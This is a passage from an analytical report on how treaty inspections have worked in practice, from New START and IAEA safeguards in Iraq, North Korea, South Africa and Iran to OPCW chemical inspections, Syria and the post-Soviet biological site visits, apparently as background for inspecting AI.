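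In January 2023, the State Department reported that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and declining to meet. It also said it could no longer determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022. The department believed Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The next month, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but his government promised to respect the treaty's limits. In response, the United States withheld its own data and most of its notifications.

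The American doubt was limited to how many warheads Russia's missiles carried. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors had counted these one missile at a time, and their findings went out of date quickly because a country with warheads in storage can add them to missiles that have room for more. Nine years of consistent counts were good evidence that Russia had declared its warheads honestly up to 2020, but much weaker evidence about 2022, and they grew weaker with each month that passed without inspections.

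Practice had still achieved something. The inspectors' procedures did not fail, and neither government walked out because the other's teams had caught it cheating. But the arrangement's value to Moscow had changed, since by 2022 Russia was fighting a war against a country that Washington was arming. The pandemic may also have mattered more than it first seemed. While visits were taking place, a government that wanted to end them had to act conspicuously. Once they had lapsed, somebody had to decide to restart them, and the treaty's opponents had only to wait. No one can test this guess, but the INF inspections of 1991, which continued through a coup, had the advantage of never having stopped.

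New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and no successor was ready. Its inspections, data exchanges and commission ended with it, as did each side's promise not to obstruct the other's satellites. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance. It doesn't depend on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. But launch notices don't show how many warheads are on the missiles that stay in their silos, and the last direct American observations of that number date from the spring of 2020 or earlier.

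## IAEA safeguards and the programme they missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors report to an organisation of nearly 180 states, whereas American and Russian missile inspectors reported to their own governments. This is partly why people who want an international inspectorate for AI so often take the agency as their model. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how its authority works. The Director General reports to a Board of Governors with 35 seats. Thirteen go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. The agency cannot impose sanctions or authorise force itself, but if the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which has both powers.

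IAEA safeguards began with a compromise that experts had warned against. Mayhew and colleagues recount that in March 1946 a board of American consultants concluded that inspection "will not be an adequate safeguard" if national governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy. Governments kept their national programmes anyway and added inspectors. According to Baker, safeguards covered only research reactors at first and later expanded to other facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. A committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors then wrote the standard agreement that the agency still uses.

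### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The agreement commits the IAEA to the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the agency set numbers for both. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limits for detection reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the important isotope for weapons, and enrichment raises that share to around 90% for a typical weapon.

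| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | within one month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | within one month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | within three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | within one year |

Inspectors check a plant much as auditors check a warehouse. The operator measures what was there at the start of a period (*B*), what arrived (*R*), what left (*L*) and what remains at the end (*E*). The inspectors examine the records and repeat a sample of the measurements. They then look at the material unaccounted for:

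$$\text{MUF}=(B+R)-(L+E)$$

At a reactor, accounting for nuclear material is mostly counting, so inspectors can see when a fuel rod is missing. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, every term in the material balance contains measurement error. A hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 1% in its annual balance, would have an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching a diversion, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Large plants therefore need far more frequent balances and other kinds of evidence.

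Seals and cameras left in place between visits reduce the need for new measurements. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not have to weigh the contents again, and a camera above a storage pond records whether anyone has moved the fuel. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that the material it measured last time is still there. If that evidence is interrupted, inspectors have to take a new inventory.

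Before 1991, nearly all of this work took place at declared facilities, and on routine visits inspectors could go only to agreed points inside them. A state didn't have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the agency. The standard agreement said that safeguards should cover all of a state's nuclear material, and it allowed "special inspections" elsewhere if the state's information was inadequate. But the agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. It checked whether declarations were correct but mostly assumed they were complete.

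### The clean record at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. In the 1980s its declared programme was mainly a research centre at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad, which had a Soviet reactor, a small French one and their fuel. Israel had bombed a larger French reactor there, Osirak, in 1981, before it started up. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and found that it matched Iraq's declarations. It matched again in November 1990, two months before the Gulf War.

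For most of that decade, Iraq was also trying to produce uranium for weapons. Its scientists chose electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had used the method for its first uranium bomb and later dropped it as inefficient. It suited Iraq because much of the design had been published and few exporters were watching for orders of the parts. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. The first production plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Other teams worked on centrifuges and on the bomb.

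The accounts for the declared fuel balanced because the secret programme used other uranium, which Iraq had extracted from its own phosphate ore or imported without declaring it. More visits to the reactors would have made the IAEA surer about the declared fuel but would not have revealed the work at Tarmiya.

Iraq also did secret work at the declared site. Its scientists irradiated uranium in the Soviet reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium, far less than the 8 kg that safeguards were designed to detect. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract uranium from the declared fuel, some of which was highly enriched, for a single bomb. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, and the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the programme. The IAEA learned of it only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes,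 fled to Jordan. A correct count of the fuel could not show what the government planned to do with it, and with visits every six months the agency might not have found out in time.

Baker writes that Iraq "nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections". This fairly describes Iraq's ambitions but is less accurate about how much material it had. The IAEA later estimated that Iraq's electromagnetic machines had produced little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, none of it close to weapons grade. Still, safeguards had given false assurance about a large industrial programme, which was exposed only because of a war fought for other reasons.

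### Three investigations

In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and accept inspections at any site. The IAEA worked with a new UN commission, and governments gave the teams satellite photographs and other intelligence. That June, guards kept one team out of a military camp near Fallujah. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw lorries leaving by another gate. Their colleagues drove after the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The lorries carried magnets for electromagnetic separation, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July.

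In September, another team found documents on the bomb's design in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi guards surrounded the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with copies. Cloth wipes of surfaces at Tuwaitha also picked up uranium particles that did not match Iraq's declarations. These methods worked, and ordinary safeguards had hardly used them. But the inspectors had the right to search a defeated country, backed by the threat of renewed bombing.

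North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since gives the date of separation. If *t* is the number of years since then, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

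$$\frac{\text{Am-241}}{\text{Pu-241}}=e^{\lambda t}-1,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 2}{14.3}\approx 0.048$$

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single operation should all give the same date. The Yongbyon samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the product that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The agency could tell that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

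In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. It showed the Board American satellite photographs of them, which was new for an agency that had been reluctant to use intelligence from its members. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal that June, but in 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of the reactor's history. A deal with Washington froze the plants for some years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, although the inspectors had caught a false declaration within months of their arrival.

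South Africa presented a different problem. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium that autumn. President F. W. de Klerk revealed only in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them before joining. The IAEA then had to judge whether the declared stock included all the weapons material, most of which came from a plant that had run without safeguards from the late 1970s to 1990.

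The inspectors used the plant's operating records to estimate how much uranium-235 had gone in and how much should have come out, then compared the result with the declared uranium and the waste. The first comparison showed an apparent gap, but after further work on the records and waste, the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The inspectors also interviewed people who had worked on the programme and watched South Africa make unusable two shafts it had dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari. Because the government had destroyed many of the weapon designs, the inspectors could check the material better than the history of the bombs.

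South Africa invited inspectors to go almost anywhere, but their conclusion still had a margin of error, and nobody could rule out a small hidden stock. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Reconstructing the past works best when a government wants to be believed and has kept good records. South Africa wanted to be believed and had most of its records, while North Korea did what it could to spoil its own.

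### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could make some repairs without a new treaty. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also changed the rule on new facilities, known as Code 3.1, so that states had to supply design information as soon as they decided to build. Other measures needed new legal powers. The Board approved them in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, whose principal author was Laura Rockwood, then an IAEA lawyer and now one of Mayhew's co-authors. Each state decides whether to accept it. The protocol made three main changes:

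- Declarations cover much more than nuclear material. A state has to report uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of each building on a nuclear site, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment.
- Under "complementary access", inspectors can visit places beyond the agreed points, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. The host may use managed access to protect commercial secrets.
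- Inspectors can take environmental samples wherever they have access. They wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles of dust for traces of enrichment or reprocessing.

Iraq's programme would have been much harder to hide under these rules. An inspector counting fuel at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door the same afternoon. Iraq could have lied about that building, but it would have had to clean it well enough that laboratory tests found no evidence. It would also have had to keep its declarations consistent with what foreign suppliers reported selling.

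Complementary access also made requests for visits less confrontational. The IAEA has used the special inspection procedure only twice, once at Romania's own invitation and once in North Korea, where the request led to a crisis. If inspectors use a procedure only when they suspect a serious violation, requesting it amounts to an accusation. Baker notes that visits to suspect sites are much more frequent under the protocol because the political bar is lower. Regular practice lets inspectors ask awkward questions without accusing the host of lying.

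Environmental sampling has also raised false suspicions by detecting real contamination whose source was unclear. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said they had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005, after comparing the particles with samples Pakistan supplied, the IAEA concluded that this was probably true of most of them.

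For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA reviews all its information each year, including accounts, inspection results, samples, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. If it finds no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. It has done so for somewhat more than seventy states in recent years. For a state with only the older agreement, the usual conclusion is that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. After the broader conclusion, the agency can make fewer routine inspections, because a state that diverted spent fuel would need somewhere to reprocess it, and the agency has looked for such places.

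The broader conclusion is still a judgement based on a serious search that found nothing, and it does not prove that there was nothing to find. It is stronger evidence than Iraq's clean record, because the search could have found a site like Tarmiya.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. Washington and London claimed that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme. Two prominent pieces of evidence were Iraq's efforts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials said were for centrifuges, and documents that appeared to show a deal to buy uranium from Niger.

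The IAEA could check both. Its experts examined the tubes, the drawings and Iraq's earlier purchases, and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, as Iraq said. The agency compared the Niger documents with other records and found that they were forgeries. On 7 March 2003, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his teams had found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed, and that their work was continuing. Inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the war, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

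The inspectors were right in 2003, but their earlier failure counted against them. Four days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney said on American television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The second claim was true of the 1980s, but Cheney ignored how the agency's methods had changed since then. The 2003 teams could search where they liked and had seven years of intrusive inspections after 1991 to build on, so their finding rested on far better evidence than the fuel counts at Tuwaitha.

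Many governments believed the IAEA. Most members of the Security Council wanted the inspections to continue, and the United States and Britain could not get a resolution authorising the war. Their case for war also relied heavily on claims about chemical and biological weapons, so the nuclear question was only part of it. The episode shows that a sound finding can convince most governments without changing the plans of those that are about to act.

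### Iran, from near-daily visits to almost none

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 without ratifying it, and stopped when the IAEA Board sent its case to the Security Council. Nine years of sanctions and negotiation followed.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers gave the IAEA more access than it had in any other country. From January 2016, Iran again applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could also monitor uranium from the ore onwards and watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover in this way. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspect site, a procedure limited the dispute to 24 days. The IAEA (2025) estimated that monitoring the deal and the protocol cost €10.4 million a year, far less than any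 of the wars that followed.

Iran kept to the deal at first, and the inspectors reported that it did, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. His administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and left out its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Evidence of compliance could not resolve complaints about things the agreement did not cover. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew heavier, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and the stricter version of Code 3.1.

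| What the IAEA could check | January 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared enrichment plants and their uranium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workshops that make and test centrifuges | Yes | No | No |
| Other places, through complementary access | Yes | No | No |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle period, inspectors were still in Iranian facilities nearly every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but the IAEA could tell much less about what Iran was doing elsewhere. Much as in Iraq before 1991, it had good evidence that Iran's declaration was correct but weak evidence that it was complete. This time the agency said so plainly. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, Director General Rafael Grossi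 repeated that without the protocol the agency could give no "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material".

The IAEA also had a specific reason for doubt. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* reported that since 2019 Iran had failed to explain credibly where the material came from or where it was. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, for the first time in twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

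The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and calculated the rest from operating records. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This agrees with the figure of ten weapons in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, though Iran would have to enrich the uranium further before making them. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen the stock for seventeen months.

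Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. The IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, before anyone had inspected the plant. Murphy and Götz (2026), in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*, report that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats suspect that it is inside a tunnel complex that was also a target. Under the stricter Code 3.1, Iran would have had to supply design information when it decided to build.

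Satellites can only partly replace inspectors. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to those tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. A photograph can show a lorry but not whether it is carrying a cylinder of uranium. Commercial images did let the agency follow damage to buildings. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

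Two attempts to restore access failed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an unofficial Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum in June under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

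In the report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and was therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Without measurements, seals or cameras, inspectors can't tell whether the uranium is still in its containers, lies under rubble or has been moved. The agency's statement is not a finding that Iran has diverted any of it. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr.

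Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports a letter in which Araghchi pointed out that the attacks of June 2025 began less than 24 hours after a Board resolution, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover. The United States has since offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

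There is no public evidence that the attackers used inspectors' data, and the locations of the main enrichment plants had been public for years. But the fear that access could help an enemy choose its targets is harder to dismiss when the enemy has bombed the sites twice. That fear doesn't fully explain Iran's conduct. Thirteen of its 22 declared facilities were undamaged in June 2025, and of those, Iran let inspectors into only the Bushehr units in the latest quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning even to the damaged plants. Iran may also want to keep its adversaries uncertain about the uranium, which is one of the few things it has left to bargain with.

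### Better methods or stronger backing

Baker argues that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all replaced weaker ones, and that Iraq's near-success in building a nuclear weapon drove governments to reform safeguards. On this view, failure helped make the regime credible, and the record gives some support. Safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed Iraq's programme, the one Libya gave up in 2003, and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Baker knows of no comparable failure where the protocol was in force.

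South Korea is a small example of the protocol working. Its protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August it admitted that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The wider reporting duties led it to disclose an experiment that ordinary accounting was unlikely to find.

But the protocol's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because states choose whether to accept it, and those with something to hide have reason to refuse, delay or withdraw. Australia, Canada and Japan can pass every year without showing that the system would catch a determined cheat. Iran applied the protocol for about two years and later for five, and stopped both times when its dispute with Western governments worsened.

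Those who put political backing first can point to North Korea, where inspectors used good science to expose a false declaration and the government then refused them access. They can also point out that inspectors had the deepest access when political support was strong. In Iraq after 1991, the Security Council was united and prepared to use force. In Iran after 2015, six powers including Russia and China supported a deal that gave Iran relief from sanctions. Inspectors had less access in Iran in 2026 than in 2016, though their instruments were no worse.

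A majority on the Board is a poor substitute for that kind of support, and inspectors' access in Iran did not grow as the majorities did. In November 2025, the Board passed a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 the vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. In September, 23 members voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, as LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. China and Russia led the group that opposed the referral or abstained, and both can veto action in the Council.

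Political backing therefore seems to matter mainly for whether inspectors get in and whether anyone acts on what they find, but it cannot make a weak method informative. No major power was obstructing the inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s, and even with full support they would have counted the same fuel rods and correctly reported that none was missing. Reform made it possible for a clean result to provide evidence about the rest of the country.

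If inspectors return to Iran's bombed plants, they will need both. They will have to find and weigh whatever uranium remains and explain any shortfall from 440.9 kg. The bombing may have buried or scattered some of that uranium. They will also have to estimate how many centrifuges Iran has made in workshops they have not entered since February 2021. The closest precedent is South Africa, where the government opened its records because it wanted the inspectors to succeed.

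## Chemical plants accepted inspection and biological laboratories did not

Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which few businesses handle. The same vessels that produce pesticides, inks and vaccines can also produce chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects private factories around the world.

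Both treaties define what they ban by its purpose. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the current biological talks in Geneva, calls this the general purpose criterion. The criterion prohibits everything relevant to the treaty unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit it. An inspector who finds a dangerous substance therefore still has to judge what it is for.

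### Trying the rules on real factories

In 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty that allowed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. No government had inspected private chemical companies for a treaty before, so from the late 1980s more than a dozen countries held national trial inspections. Officials inspected a plant in their own country under the draft rules and reported the results to the other negotiators. The United States held one in 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, list a trial that New Zealand reported in February 1991. The body's list from a year later includes an Australian trial and a survey of Australia's chemical industry.

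The trials helped show where the trade secrets were. An inspector could check that a plant had made no nerve agent without seeing the recipe for its legal product. But some of the evidence was in records of raw materials, yields and batches, from which a competitor could work out a process or its cost. Plants that made many products in the same equipment were especially difficult, because a full account of one chemical could require the history of all the others. To protect trade secrets, the treaty allowed inspectors to read sensitive papers at the plant without taking them away, and to analyse samples there.

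Like the American rehearsals for the INF Treaty, these trials used honest hosts, so they did not test whether inspectors would catch a company that was hiding something.

Chemical companies also helped design the rules. Their associations in the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and in 1989 company representatives met officials from more than sixty governments in Canberra. Iraq had embarrassed the industry by making its chemical weapons partly with materials and equipment from Western firms. The treaty would restrict trade with countries that did not join. Before the US Senate voted in April 1997, the American association lobbied for ratification and warned that exports worth $600 million a year were at risk.

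Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that secrets were safe. She told senators that soil and water samples taken near rocket propellant plants had revealed classified information about the propellant. The United States limited its acceptance of inspection even though industry supported it. A 1998 American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such right of refusal.

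### What happens during a visit

The convention sorts chemicals by their usefulness for weapons and their importance to industry. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and a few of their closest ingredients, which states may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Most industry inspections go to other plants:

| What the plant makes | Example | Notice to the host | Normal limit on the visit |
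|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard agent | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals in large amounts | Many ordinary industrial products | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A visit begins with a briefing on the plant's layout and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the production area, compare equipment and records with the declaration, and sometimes take samples. They look for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals, and at a Schedule 2 plant they also check that nobody has diverted the declared material.

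Managed access lets the host protect information unrelated to these questions. Managers can cover a control panel or show only part of a document, but they should then offer another way to resolve the inspectors' doubts. The instrument that analyses samples can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares each sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. Inspectors can then learn that a vial contains no sarin without finding out which new product is in it.

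Hosts need training too. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, has a manual for the officers who escort OPCW teams through chemical plants. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the OPCW inspectorate has about 100 people and that a seven-year limit on employment already drives expertise away.

The OPCW has usually planned 241 industry inspections a year. The convention had 191 members (now 193) when Diplomat Magazine reported the 3,000th such inspection, and over 80 of them had industries open to inspection. About 169 of the yearly inspections go to the more than 4,000 plants in the table's last row, so on average each plant gets a visit less than once in twenty years. At that rate, inspection may discourage a company from misusing a declared plant, but a clean record is very weak evidence about any single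 plant.

The OPCW watched the destruction of weapons much more closely. According to NACWC, members declared 70,493 tonnes of weapons in the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes of less lethal ones, and the OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at destruction sites. Fourteen countries declared 97 production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared by then. These are large achievements, but like the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty, they cover only what governments had admitted to having.

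### The challenge inspection that no state has requested

For undeclared weapons, the convention provides the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and as Wasil and colleagues note, the accused state cannot refuse. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accuser names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
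2. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive. That takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes.
3. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The inspectors can then watch vehicles leaving while the two sides negotiate the exact boundary.
4. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

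Once inspectors are inside, the host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random. If they pick 5 of 20 similar rooms, they have a 25% chance of entering the one room that matters, and the host cannot know in advance which rooms they will pick. Britain developed many of these methods through practice inspections at its own sensitive military sites, starting in 1988. Britain and Germany also reported two joint practice challenge inspections in February 1991, and the OPCW and its members have held further exercises since the treaty took effect. These exercises improved the procedure, but the accusations were invented and the hosts were willing.

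No state has requested a real challenge inspection in 29 years. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes how negotiators first imagined such inspections as a dramatic last resort. That reputation seems to have lasted. As with the IAEA's special inspections, each year without a request makes the next request more dramatic. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence sources. If a guilty host uses the 108 hours to clean up, the inspection will make it look compliant.

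Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states leave challenge inspections unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but doesn't explain why nobody has challenged a state without such a patron. Governments also have less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed which agent the attackers had used. Britain blames Russia for the attack, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also accuses it of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. But Britain has not demanded a challenge inspection in Russia.

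### Syria after its declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and despite the civil war, an international operation had removed them from the country by June 2014.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2014 the OPCW formed a team to compare it with documents, interviews and samples. Samples from a military research centre contained traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that Syria's account did not explain. Syria amended its declaration many times, adding research and production sites, but most of the team's questions remained open. Other investigators established that government forces had used sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United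 Nations, so OPCW members voted the next year to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to look more widely. According to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026), the OPCW had information about more than 100 possible sites in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By January 2026, its teams had visited 19 locations, only four of which Syria had previously declared. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that the government had also handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents.

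Some of the help came from chemical weapons experts of the old regime, who shared information in August 2025 about a site with undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW asked the authorities to guard the items where they were, and inspectors could not visit until 2026 because the area was unsafe. In May 2026 inspectors found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, which Syria then added to its declaration. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. According to the state news agency SANA, this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014. By October, Syria had regained its rights, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office noted with approval.

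The investigators had been right to keep questioning Syria's declaration. Unlike the IAEA in Iraq before 1991, the OPCW told its members for a decade that it could not consider the declaration complete. But the bombs were found only after a new government took power, just as Libya disclosed hidden mustard shells only after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. In both countries, inspectors accounted for the declared weapons long before they learned where the others were.

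### Visits to Russian and American biological sites

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history, partly inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989.

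In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes. They saw chambers for testing how explosions spread germs, and some of their hosts gave evasive answers. A Soviet team visited American sites that December. One of its members, the Biopreparat official Ken Alibek, later wrote that he saw no sign of a continuing American weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted the team to report one.

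President Yeltsin banned the Russian programme in 1992. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews, and audio and video recording. Visits to military sites would follow. The written terms gave inspectors better access than the chemical convention did.

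British and American teams went to Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At Pokrov, an animal vaccine centre, they found hardened bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in huge numbers of eggs. This looked to the visitors like wartime production capacity, but their hosts would not admit to this. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. One was a Pfizer plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the US Army had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians treated the remaining old equipment as evidence of a reserve weapons plant.

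The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped in 1994. The main Russian military biological institutes remained closed to foreign inspectors. Each side was more suspicious of the other after the visits than before them.

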